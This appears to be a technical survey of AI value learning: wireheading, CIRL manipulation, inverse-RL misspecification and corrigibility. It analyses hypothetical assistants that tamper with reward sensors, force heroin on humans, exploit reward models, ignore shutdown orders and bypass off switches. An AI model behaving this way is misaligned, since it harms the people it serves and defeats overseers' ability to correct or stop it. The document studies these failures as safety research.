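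Taylor said this design was inconsistent with the literature on inverse reinforcement learning and CIRL, and that as far as she knew, nobody had advocated it as a good way to learn human values. Christiano also asked whether anyone had proposed using two models in this way. Four months earlier, Everitt and Hutter had published such a design in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, though they presented it as one that needed fixing. The agent in that paper uses a distribution B to predict states and rewards, and a distribution C to infer the utility function from the reward it sees.

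In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess agent has two hypotheses. With probability 2/3, losing is worth −1, and with probability 1/3 it is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. Losing on purpose has an expected value of −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the agent ought to prefer the neutral position. But it can also set its own sensor to show a reward of 1 whatever happens. Under B, the sensor will then show 1. Under C, which treats the reading as accurate, only the hypothesis that losing is good can explain a reward of 1 after a loss. The agent therefore expects to become certain of that hypothesis. It values losing with the altered sensor at 1, so it alters the sensor and loses. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent of this kind, left unconstrained, values every action at exactly the reward it expects to observe, so it is no safer than an ordinary reward maximiser. They add that inverse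 reinforcement learning fits their framework and has the same weakness in its most straightforward implementations.

Taylor's statement about advocacy is still correct, because Everitt and Hutter recommend a constrained agent. It may take an action only if B and C give the same probability to every reward in each state the action might lead to. They show that the average of the agent's possible later beliefs then equals its present belief. In the heroin example, the two models give different probabilities for "I like it" after an injection (100% and 44%), so a constraint of this kind would forbid the injection. In a toy experiment with twenty states, a reward maximiser always chose a state where its sensor read the maximum, while under most settings the constrained agent could choose only states where the sensor was accurate.

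One advantage of the constraint is that the designer doesn't have to list the ways an agent might tamper with its evidence. But it requires the two distributions to agree wherever nobody has tampered with anything, and a poor human model will mispredict people in many harmless situations. The constraint would then forbid harmless actions too, perhaps all of them. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one action passes, and they leave open how well approximate agreement would work.

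A second model can also remove the motive. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing a value learner by asking whether it would expect to gain from pressing a magic button that could rewrite human brains. If it would, the post proposes that the agent predict changes in its own values with a model that leaves out its influence on them. The post says this model "doesn't have to be right, it just has to exist." In the heroin example, the agent would assume a 44% chance of hearing "I like it" after an injection, however well it could really predict the answer, and would again score injecting at −1. The post admits that this is a kind of doublethink. In effect, the agent uses the value model's own forecast for the one purpose where a better forecast is dangerous.

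### Why a designer might end up with two models

Christiano couldn't see why anyone would want a second model. He argued that an agent with a bad value model will do badly anyway, and that a separate forecaster doesn't improve the value model. Armstrong answered that the two models serve different purposes. The forecaster only has to predict what people will do, which makes it objective but useless for finding out what they value. The value model has to specify how far their actions reflect their values, through assumptions about their rationality, knowledge and biases.

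That difference suggests how an agent could acquire two models without anyone designing it that way. Data can correct a forecast of behaviour, which is observable, but can't correct an interpretation as directly, because nobody observes θ. Taylor asked Armstrong whether he worried that the original model would predict badly and the AI would replace it over time.

Suppose her single-model assistant works in a hospital and hears twenty patients in a row say that they like the opioid a doctor has given them. If the patients' tastes are independent, its model gives this a probability of 0.44²⁰, less than one in ten million, so the model needs repair. The engineers could repair it in at least two ways that would predict the patients' words perfectly. They could add the hypothesis that drugged people say they like the drug whether or not they do. An assistant that accepts this hypothesis learns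 nothing from a patient's "I like it", so its belief that the patient likes the drug stays at 40% and it values a dose at −1. Or they could train a better forecaster of what patients say and leave the interpretation of those words as it was. The result is Taylor's two-model agent, which values a dose at +2.27.

Christiano is right that a bad value model leads to bad results in either design. But an agent with a good forecaster and a bad value model will seek out misleading evidence, whereas an agent with one bad model is mistaken when such evidence happens to arrive.

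### A reward for being forced

Armstrong rejected Taylor's reconstruction with "No, that's not it!" His agent keeps its forecasts and interpretations consistent by assuming that the human is always rational and changing the reward to fit. In his example, the agent forecasts that people given heroin will take more and people not given it won't. Both choices are rational for someone who likes heroin if it has been forced on them and dislikes it otherwise. In a similar example, an AI threatens someone with a gun and tells them to report that they are maximally happy. Under a sensible model, the person is lying, but under one that assumes rationality, people really like being threatened this way.

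Forbidding rewards that refer to force would not be enough. Armstrong pointed out that the reward could depend on an unrelated event that happens only when the AI forces heroin on the human. If a light comes on whenever the drug pump runs, "likes heroin when the light is on" fits the behaviour as well as "likes heroin when forced".

Armstrong formalised the idea in a later post, *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*. The first step of the game earns no reward, and nobody's action in it affects the next state of the world. At that step, the assistant can take a manipulative action a′, such as drugging the human, tricking them or operating on their brain. Let I′ be 1 if the assistant takes a′ and 0 if it doesn't. A human left alone acts optimally for the reward parameter θ, and a manipulated human acts optimally for a different parameter θ′. The human's policy is then a compound of the two optimal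 policies:

π = (1 − I′) π_θ + I′ π_θ′

CIRL allows this policy because its definition lets the human's actions depend on everything that has happened so far. On one interpretation, the human wants θ throughout and a′ makes them act irrationally. Most people would say this about the heroin. But the behaviour alone doesn't establish it, as the next section explains, so the assistant would need extra assumptions about which influences impair a person's judgement. Armstrong adds that if the assistant could already recognise all its manipulative actions, there would be no problem to solve.

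The other interpretation is that the human is rational and has a compound reward:

R_θ″ = (1 − I′) R_θ + I′ R_θ′

Strictly, CIRL excludes this, because its reward function takes only the current state and actions as input, and I′ depends on the past. But this is a weak safeguard, since any realistic description of the state after an injection includes the drug in the human's blood. A reward that depends on the current state can then differ between the two situations.

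An assistant that accepts the compound reward satisfies all three premises of the argument against steering. It believes that θ″ was fixed before it acted and determines the score, and it uses one joint model to both predict and interpret the human. It expects a human left alone to refuse heroin and a drugged human to ask for more, so neither response changes its belief. The assistant can't shift its expected belief and doesn't try to, but it is wrong about the reward because the human's real parameter is θ.

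### The missing comparison

Whether this assistant injects the human depends on how the two parts of the compound reward compare, and the human's choices may say nothing about that. Suppose that, for a human left alone, a day without heroin is worth 1 and a day with it is worth 0. After a forced injection, more heroin is worth k and no more is worth 0. Consider two values of k:

| | Left alone, the human | After a forced injection, the human | Value of leaving the human alone | Value of injecting, then supplying more |
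|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | refuses heroin | asks for more | 1 | 10 |
| k = 0.1 | refuses heroin | asks for more | 1 | 0.1 |

The human behaves identically in both rows, but an assistant that believes k = 10 injects the human and one that believes k = 0.1 doesn't. The human's behaviour is the same because of a general fact that Armstrong uses, which is that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Since only one part of the compound reward applies to the human at a time, the assistant can rescale either part separately and still fit the behaviour.

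The assistant's choice has to depend on its prior over k, and a prior that looks neutral may not be neutral. If the designer considers k = 10 and k = 0.1 equally likely, reasoning that the forced part could as easily be ten times larger as ten times smaller, the expected value of k is 5.05, and the assistant injects the human.

Modeling the human as Boltzmann-rational instead of perfectly rational narrows the possible rewards, but it can make the answer worse. In the Boltzmann model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the frequency of mistakes determines the scale of the inferred reward. Suppose β = 1, and a human left alone refuses heroin 90% of the time, while an addicted one takes it 99.99% of the time. The inferred difference in value between the two options is ln 9, or about 2.2, for the first human, and ln 9,999, or about 9.2, for the second. Compulsion is thus counted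 as a strong preference, and if the worse option is worth 0 in each situation, injecting the human with heroin looks about four times as valuable as leaving them alone.

Choice frequencies also don't determine the added constant. If every outcome after a forced injection were worth 20 less, an addicted human would still make the same choices at the same rates, but the assistant would have good reason not to inject people. Evidence about that constant has to come from a human choosing whether to be injected.

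Armstrong briefly mentions the possibility that the human, who also acts at the first step, could use that action to show which set of preferences they would rather have. They would need to know that the assistant might manipulate them, and have some way to express their choice. Both conditions would often hold in the heroin example. A person who sees the syringe and backs away has made the missing comparison, and an assistant that assumes the person is rational must conclude that they would be worse off after the injection. This helps least against manipulation that people don't notice. People don't back away from flattery or propaganda they haven't recognised, so the assistant sees only how they behave afterwards.

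As another remedy, Armstrong considers choosing the prior so that the two parts have comparable value, which would leave the assistant no reason to prefer either. But it is hard to say which rewards are compound. Let A be the compound reward above, and let B be its mirror image, which follows R_θ after manipulation and R_θ′ without it. Then R_θ equals (1 − I′)A + I′B, so if A and B count as basic, the ordinary reward R_θ is the compound one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same puzzle with "grue", an invented colour word that means one thing before a certain date and another after it. A preference for simple hypotheses might determine which rewards count as basic, but Armstrong doubts that it would do so correctly, because a drugged human behaves roughly like a machine for activating opioid receptors, which is much simpler to describe than an actual person.

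A commenter on that post questioned how much of this CIRL can express. Both players observe the state of the world, but the assistant can't observe the human's mind, so representing a manipulated mind would require another hidden state that the assistant's actions can affect. The commenter also asked whether the flaw was serious, and how anyone could expect an AI to do better than a person who is irrational or can't work out what they want. Armstrong replied that he considered the problem fundamental. The heroin example supports him, because the human in it knew what they wanted until the assistant intervened.

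### How much of Armstrong's claim survives

Armstrong's post originally described an assistant that forces a human to confirm that some easy reward is the correct one. The agent with a compound reward thinks it already knows the reward, so it has no use for a confirmation. Instead, it moves the human into the circumstances where that compound reward is highest. Christiano and Taylor were right about the case as originally worded. An agent with one joint model, and with values upstream of its actions, expects to gain nothing by producing a convenient answer. This holds however wrong the model is, because their result is about the agent's own expectations.

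Armstrong showed that this result protects people less than it seems to. It rules out a motive to change beliefs, but the assistant could still have a motive to change people if it has misread their changed behaviour as a preference for having been changed. Taylor's assistant was safe from this because its two candidate utility functions concerned only whether the human liked heroin, so neither allowed forced heroin to be good and freely chosen heroin bad. A designer could deliberately keep to such a narrow set, but it would leave out things people care about, including how they came to be in a situation. For example, someone may reasonably value a gift more than the same object bought under pressure. A set of rewards that can express this preference can also express a preference for heroin if it was forced on the person.

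The compound reward must also be more probable than other explanations. In the hospital, the assistant could explain the patients' words by supposing that drugs distort what people say, or that people like opioids once they have had them. If both hypotheses predict the same words, hearing more of those words will not change the hypotheses' relative odds, so the choice between them depends on the prior. Under the first hypothesis, the assistant gives proper weight to the human's distress before an injection.

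Christiano had said that the natural approach was to model people's statements as depending on hidden preferences, and that such a model would discount statements made under pressure. That is true if the model includes how pressure affects people, but the model in Armstrong's gun example leaves this out. Their remaining disagreement was about who should solve this problem. Christiano thought it was fair to object that nobody knows how to write down a good model of how preferences lead to behaviour, but he considered this a different criticism from the charge of manipulative learning. Armstrong said he was avoiding the Bayesian approach because he hadn't seen a decent version of it proposed.

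### Forecasting and value inference in later work

Armstrong's later theory treats the two-model agent as the general case. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, a post about his work with Jan Leike and Laurent Orseau, already defines reward learning in the broad sense given earlier, with the learning rule separate from the model of the environment. In the 2020 paper by Armstrong and colleagues, the value of a policy π at the start of play is

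V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

Here the prior over environments ξ predicts the history, and the learning rule ρ interprets it. Taylor's score has the same form, with P in place of ξ and Q in place of ρ. The formula doesn't require the two to agree, and if they disagree as they do in the heroin example, the process is riggable, because injecting the human moves the expected belief from 40% to 73%. In an uninfluenceable process, the two agree by definition, because ρ's conclusions must follow from what ξ implies about the environment. Christiano asked for much the same thing in 2016, and the paper restates his assumption as a property that a learning process may or may not have.

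Most work on assistance games uses a single model of the human. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that earlier researchers reduced these games to partially observable Markov decision processes, in which an agent plans while uncertain about a hidden state. If θ is part of that hidden state, the assistant uses the same probabilities to predict the human's actions and to learn from them, so an agent that solves such a problem exactly can't be Taylor's two-model agent.

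Exact solutions become impractical as the set of possible goals grows. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier assistance games had around ten possible reward parameters or fewer, and an assistant can apply Bayes' rule directly to that many. Their Minecraft game has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so any assistant has to approximate. If it approximates the human's next action and the human's goal separately, the two estimates may disagree even though the designer started from one joint model. Small disagreements need not matter. In the heroin example, the forecast had to rise from 44% to 61% before the agent would inject anyone. But a planner searches for actions with high scores, and an action may score well because the two estimates disagree about it.

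Reinforcement learning from human feedback separates the two jobs. A reward model infers what people want from their comparisons of answers, and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the optimisation relies only on reward models. The chatbot learns separately, from large amounts of text, how people respond, and nothing makes this knowledge agree with the reward model's assumptions about the people who gave the feedback. In the simplest version, developers finish the reward model before they optimise the chatbot against it. The chatbot then can't steer what the reward model learns, although it may still exploit the reward model's mistakes. This changes if developers keep updating the reward model on people's reactions and reward the chatbot for its score across those updates. If the chatbot can foresee how its answers will change those reactions, and the reward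 model takes the reactions at face value, the system has the same structure as Taylor's two-model agent.

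## How far a wrong human model distorts the inferred reward

A wrong human model can do harm without giving the robot any motive to manipulate people. Suppose the coffee tin always stands in front of the tea tin, and a half-asleep woman takes whichever tin is in front. The robot's model ignores the tins' positions and assumes she takes the drink she prefers 88% of the time. Each time she takes the coffee, the robot's odds that she prefers it rise by a factor of 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3, so it goes from 30% to 99.99% certain in five mornings. It hasn't moved the tins or asked her a leading question. If she actually prefers tea, watching her for another year will only make the robot more certain of the wrong answer.

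### Reward and irrationality

If someone moves the tea tin to the front and she takes it, the robot's forecast is wrong, and it may learn that she takes whichever tin is in front. That improves its forecasts, but it still can't tell whether she does this out of habit or because she likes whatever is in front. The robot never sees the reward or θ, so the designer has to settle the question, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues pointed out.

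Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and p is a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's good sense, biases and carelessness. To learn about R from a policy π, an assistant needs the likelihood

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

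and this is undefined until someone supplies P(p), a prior over planners.

Suppose the robot already knows that the woman will always take coffee, so that further observation can teach it nothing. At least three pairs fit:

- She takes what is worth most to her, and coffee is worth 1 and tea 0.
- She takes what is worth least to her, and coffee is worth −1 and tea 0.
- She takes coffee whatever it is worth, and both drinks are worth 0.

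The second pair is the negation of the first. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, however complicated the person is. A robot that accepts the second pair will predict her behavior perfectly but try to keep coffee away from her.

Any reward function fits any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward, as in the third pair. Watching the person in more situations may not help. This is why Armstrong's assistant couldn't tell from behaviour alone whether a drugged human was irrational or really wanted more heroin.

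Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. A program for the first pair needs little more than two added minus signs to become a program for the second, so simplicity barely distinguishes them.

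Simplicity may even favour absurd pairs of planner and reward. A program that outputs a pair can also output the policy, by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But it takes very little to turn the policy into a pair in which the person is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do. A sensible pair has to contain more. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of those people would have to specify how strong this bias is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to specify what counts as a mistake, and people's judgements about that vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

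The argument about negation is the stronger of the two, since it needs only a programming language that can express negation in little code. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex than absurd ones, and they support the conjecture with examples like these.

They conclude that designers have to add *normative assumptions* about what counts as approximately rational and which rewards are likely. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People must share some of them, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. One such assumption is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people usually choose what is better for them. This rules out both the second and third pairs. The designer then needs to know how much harm results if the model is only roughly right.

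### Which errors inference tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyze how a wrong human model affects the reward inferred by an assistant with unlimited data. Let f be the assumed human model, which gives a policy for each reward function, and let g be the way the human actually behaves. If the true reward is R\*, the assistant sees the policy g(R\*) and infers some reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R\*). The model f is robust to the error if every such R̂ is equivalent to R\*. The weaker of their two standards of equivalence requires R̂ and R\* to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

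| Assumed human model | Same optimal policies if the human | Same ranking of all policies if the human |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | is Boltzmann-rational with a different β |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly | (no simple description) | gives the bonus a different weight |
| Perfectly rational | differs in no way from the model | (not guaranteed even with a correct model) |

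The Boltzmann-rational model does best. It works, for example, for a person who takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. But to recover the whole ranking, any error in the assistant's β must be by the same factor everywhere. Suppose the right drink is worth 2 to the woman in the morning and 1 in the evening. She is sleepier in the morning, with a β of 0.5 compared with 2 in the evening, so she takes the tin she prefers 73% of the time in the morning and 88% in the evening. An assistant that assumes one β for the whole day infers that the evening drink matters twice as much. It still makes the right drink each time, but if it can make only one of them, it makes the evening drink, even though the morning drink matters more to her.

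With little data, even a uniformly wrong β can change what a Bayesian assistant does, because β determines how much weight behaviour gets against the prior. After the woman's first reach for the coffee tin, the robot with a 30% prior makes coffee if it assumes a β above about 0.85, and tea otherwise. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that an assistant which ignores its prior and uses the θ that best explains the orders it has received acts the same way whatever β it assumes. The Bayesian assistant is optimal if its model is right, but this cruder one is less sensitive to a wrong β.

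When choices have delayed effects, a human model also needs a discount factor and a transition function. Skalse and Abate proved that if either is wrong at all, none of the standard models can guarantee even the right optimal policies. But they presumed a small error would still leave the learned reward nearly right.

A year later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that there is no such guarantee. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. To do this, they remove the parts of each function that don't affect how it ranks policies, rescale the remainders to length 1, and take half the distance between them. Functions at distance 0 rank all policies the same way, and functions at distance 1 rank them in opposite ways. A human model is *ε-robust* to an error if the learned reward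 is always within ε of the true one. (The definition also requires this when the model is correct, and excludes human behavior that is impossible under the model.) If the discount factor or the transition function is even slightly wrong, the standard models are not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. At a distance of 0.5, the angle between the two rescaled rewards is 60 degrees.

A choice between a reward now and a larger one later shows how a small error can have this effect. Suppose a person can have 901 now or 1,000 one step later, and their discount factor is 0.9. The later reward is worth 900 to them now, so taking the 901 is better by 1, and the assistant can learn only that difference from their choices. The designer correctly tells the assistant to plan with a factor of 0.9, but wrongly believes that people choose a little impatiently, as if the factor were 0.89. Suppose also that the assistant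 knows the later reward is 1,000. Under its human model, the person values that reward at 890 when choosing, so the assistant adds the difference of 1 and concludes that the immediate reward is worth 891. When it plans with 0.9, it values the later reward at 900, so it makes the person wait.

Reducing the designer's error to 0.001 doesn't rule this out, because the same reversal happens with 9,001 now and 10,000 later. With a smaller error, a reversal requires rewards that are larger relative to the difference between the options. A limit on the size of rewards would therefore prevent such reversals once the error was small enough. Skalse and Abate mention that narrowing the set of candidate rewards might get around their results, but warn that the true reward has to stay in the set.

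The person in the example loses only 1 out of 901. This counts as a complete reversal because the distance doesn't depend on how much reward is at stake. The same limitation applies to another of their theorems, under which an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can almost completely reverse the inferred reward for any continuous human model. When β is 2, the woman takes coffee 50.5% of the time if she prefers it by 0.01, and 49.5% of the time if she prefers tea by 0.01. A robot that misjudges this frequency by one percentage point gets her preference backwards, and she loses 0.01 as a result. These theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that typical errors cause large losses.

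### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion using different measures in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their assistant picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely. They measure the error in θ by the squared distance between the estimate and the true value, and the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which increases as the model gets worse at predicting the human's actions.

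Their first theorem shows that even a small error in the human model can badly distort the inferred reward. For any data set from a task with continuous actions, and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible human who stays within that limit and would be likely to produce those data, but whose true θ is so far from the estimate that the squared error is more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the human's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. These spikes can be narrow enough to leave the human's overall behaviour almost unchanged, but the estimate depends entirely on the recorded actions.

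Hong and colleagues consider such a human contrived, and exclude this case with a condition called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as θ changes, at a rate of at least some c > 0. Roughly, once a rising reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, a further rise can't make vanilla more likely again. Under this condition,

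average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where the first average is over possible data sets and the second is over the states that the human visits. If the model's divergence halves, so does the bound.

They also bound the divergence for particular mistakes. If the model assumes a discount factor γ̂ when the human's is γ, the divergence is at most

2 |A| R_max |γ̂ − γ| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ))

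where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. This bound is proportional to the error in the discount factor, which is possible because R_max limits the size of rewards. But it can be very loose. With two actions, a largest reward of 1, and factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of about 3.6. A model that gave less than 3% probability to an action the human always takes would do no worse. The factor 2/c can be large too. For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. If some θ makes the person 99% reliable, c is at most 0.0099, and the bound multiplies the divergence by at least 200.

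The experiments in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* are better evidence that ordinary errors are manageable. In three grid worlds, a simulated human could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or go on to a goal whose value the learner had to infer. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated humans underestimated this rate, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, the learner had to infer the pad's position from simulated players who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play.

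The researchers also collected games from 10 people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these people, then gradually shifted the assumed human model from near-perfect play to the imitation. The error in θ shrank as the model improved, and no small model error led to a terrible estimate. But θ was a single number in each of these tasks, so an error about one part of the reward couldn't hide an error about another, the way it did in the discount example.

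Skalse and Abate object that this work assumes only one reward fits the data best, doesn't establish when to expect log-concavity, and uses a distance measure that is a poor guide to behaviour. Under that measure, a reward function and the same function multiplied by 1,000 are far apart even though they favour the same policies, while a tiny reward and its negation are close together even though they favour opposite ones. Their own measure avoids this last problem but doesn't account for the stakes, so neither measure directly gives the loss to the person.

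Assuming the wrong kind of human model can badly distort the inferred reward even in small tasks. *Human irrationality* compared an assistant that knew its human's bias with one that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 10. In random decision problems and a simulated driving task, the false assumption harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one grid world, a human who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a reward at the bottom because they can't see a larger one at the top. The assistant that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the bottom reward is worth nearly as much as the top one.

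### Later work on identifying rewards

Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expects human models learned from data to be more accurate but never entirely free of errors. Even a correct model leaves some ambiguity about the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if the discount factor γ and transition function are known, a standard noisy-choice model determines the reward only up to a *potential*, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step from s to s′ leaves behaviour unchanged. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) picks out one reward by imposing extra conditions on it and bounds the error in estimating it, but these bounds assume that the human model is right. If the model is wrong, the method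 still produces a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier models of suboptimal people assumed a fixed policy, and instead studies someone who is still learning. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) asks how far behaviour reveals an agent's model of the world as well as its reward. For example, the woman in the kitchen might take the coffee tin because she wants tea and believes the tin contains it.

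*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where designers apply the Boltzmann formula to two answers at a time. People comparing four answers, a, b, c and d, prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these circular preferences, so the fitted scores are a compromise. When each answer is weighted by how often the chatbot gives it, the average log-odds in people's choices favour the group {a, b} over {c, d}, but the best-fitting reward gives {c, d} the higher average score.

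### A sign error in the reward family

The assistants discussed so far misunderstood the person but had the true reward among their candidates. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers an assistant whose list of candidate rewards is wrong. It chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ and tells the assistant which action to take. With 10% probability, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the assistant uses 2 + 52θ.

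| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, miscoded value | 2 | 54 |

If θ is 1, the human orders the safe action. A correctly coded assistant infers θ from this and obeys. In the miscoded assistant's model, the risky action is better whatever θ is, so the order never makes sense. The assistant treats it as one of the human errors that its model allows for less than 1% of the time, learns nothing about θ, and takes the risky action, which it values at 28. This happens in 10% × 50% = 5% of games. The human gets −50 in each of these games, and together they contribute −2.5 to the average. The other 95% of games contribute at most 1.45, so the average is no better than −1.05 whatever orders the human gives.

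Adding an off switch doesn't help if the assistant decides for itself whether to obey it. Suppose the human can order the assistant to stop after it has started the risky action, and stopping is worth 0. The miscoded assistant expects at least 2 from continuing, so it carries on. The off-switch game theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the assistant's posterior is correct. This assistant has no motive to manipulate the human's orders, since they don't affect what it does.

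### Broader priors

One reply is that the assistant should have considered more possibilities. Suppose the miscoded assistant gave a 1% prior probability to the sign being wrong, and thought the human would name the wrong action 0.5% of the time. The human would almost certainly order the safe action if the sign were wrong and θ were 1, and would otherwise order it only by mistake. Hearing that order would raise the probability that the sign is wrong and θ is 1 from 0.5% to 50%. The expected value of the risky action would fall from about 27 to about −11, and the assistant would obey.

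Simulations by Milli and colleagues support this reply. In their model, each action has a list of numerical features, and θ is the list of weights the human gives them. A robot that included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to at first, but eventually did as well as possible. A robot that left out features the human cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that followed every order.

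Carey objects that an assistant would be safe in this way only if it were uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact Bayesian reasoning is intractable, so engineers would have to use approximations, which could contain their own errors. It also matters what the assistant is uncertain about. Adding candidate rewards helped because the assistant was still sure that the human usually gives good orders. If the kitchen robot also thought it equally likely that the woman takes what she likes most or what she likes least, it could learn nothing about her tastes from seeing her reach for the coffee tin.

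### Checking the model against orders

Milli and colleagues also propose a test that an assistant can run on itself during a trial period in which it obeys every order. After each order, it finds the θ that best explains that order alone, and checks whether this θ would have led it to choose the same action. The actions should almost always match if its features are right, so if they differ too often, the assistant concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. Suppose a robot scores drinks only by size and strength, and can serve a small weak one, a medium one or a large strong one. The woman orders the medium one because only that cup has a lid. No weights on size and strength make the medium drink better than both of the others, so the robot can tell that its model is missing something.

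In their simulations, a robot that used ten orders for this test did better than a robot that skipped the test when it lacked features, and just as well when it didn't. The test would also expose the sign error if the two players repeated Carey's game many times with θ equal to 1, because the miscoded assistant wouldn't choose the safe action under either value of θ.

Carey describes an error that a trial of the assistant's predictions would miss. The assistant's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always carries out the bad one. During the trial, the human keeps ordering the good action, and the assistant predicts every order correctly. After the trial, it takes the bad action every time, so if the good action is shutting down, it will ignore every order to shut down. The negated pair in the kitchen raises a similar problem for any test that relies on prediction,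 because it predicts behaviour exactly as well as the correct pair.

### A hard-coded stop

Carey also considers separate code that stops the assistant whenever the human says so, whatever the assistant has concluded about θ. The human can then order the safe action every time and say "stop" if the assistant does anything else. A correctly coded assistant obeys, for a reward of 1, and the human stops a miscoded one, for a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. A human who lets the risky action go ahead when θ is 0 can raise the average to 1.45.

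This works only if the assistant can't bypass the switch. The miscoded assistant expects the human to say "stop" by mistake occasionally, so it will take a route to the risky action that avoids the switch if there is one. Designers could offer it a large reward for shutting down, but then a correctly coded assistant shuts down too, and the game is worth 0.

Engineers could instead make the reward for stopping equal to what the assistant would expect from carrying on, an idea of Armstrong's called *utility indifference*. In the simple version that Carey examines, the assistant leaves the switch alone if bypassing it would leave the assistant worse off, but bypasses it for even a trivial gain, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts. Carey argues for a small stop module that engineers can verify, and for giving the assistant some reason to keep the module even when the rest of its model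 is wrong. Nayebi later pursued a similar goal with five ranked utilities.

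## When the agent can change what people want

In the examples so far, the human's true preferences stayed fixed, even when the assistant misread them. Suppose the woman in the kitchen has drunk coffee for years, but after a month with the robot she asks for tea every morning. Her requests would be the same under three different explanations. She may have tried tea for the first time and discovered she likes it better, in which case θ favoured tea all along. The robot may have put the coffee out of reach, so she asks for tea even though she still prefers coffee. Or a month of drinking the robot's tea may have given her a taste for tea she didn't have before.

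If the person made a discovery or gave in to pressure, θ is still fixed, and the argument against steering still applies. If her taste changed, the robot's actions affected θ, and the derivation fails at its last step, which replaced P(θ | π) with P(θ). The robot can then shift its average belief by changing θ.

A learner with a perfect model can gain by changing what people want. In the earlier example of an easy reward and a hard one, suppose the assistant could make people who want the hard thing want the easy thing instead. It would earn 10 every time, compared with 5.5 for asking honestly, and all its beliefs about them would be true.

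### Discovering a preference

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies an assistant helping a human who is still learning what they like. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options, called arms, that give random rewards. A parameter θ, drawn at random before the first round, determines each arm's reward distribution. In each round, the human asks for an arm, the assistant pulls that arm or a different one, and the human receives the reward. The assistant sees the requests but never the rewards.

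Suppose the woman knows that a cup of coffee is worth 0.6 to her. A cup of tea is worth 1 on 80% of mornings and 0 on the rest, so tea is better on average, but she has never tried it. She tries one cup, and from then on asks for whichever drink has the better average so far. If that first cup is worth 0, she goes back to coffee for good. A robot that assumes she already knows her tastes and serves whatever she asks for most often will keep serving coffee. Chan and colleagues prove that a greedy learner paired with a robot that follows the most frequent request can go on losing reward indefinitely.

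A robot that knows the human is still learning what she likes can sometimes serve tea when she asks for coffee. After two good cups, her average for tea rises from 0 to about 0.67, and she starts asking for it. Chan and colleagues prove that this works whenever the human asks most often for the option with the best average so far. The robot must keep trying every option, but less and less often, and serve her most frequent request the rest of the time. In the good policies they computed for a variant of the game, the robot first explored on the human's behalf, then watched what she chose, and then acted on what it had learned. The exploring phase disappeared if the human already knew the rewards.

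People who learn well by themselves are not always the easiest to help. Someone who repeats a choice after a good result and switches after a bad one will keep making poor choices forever when working alone. But if every result is either good or bad, an assistant can tell from each of that person's requests whether the last result was good. Chan and colleagues show that the pair can then do as well as the best possible learner who sees the rewards directly.

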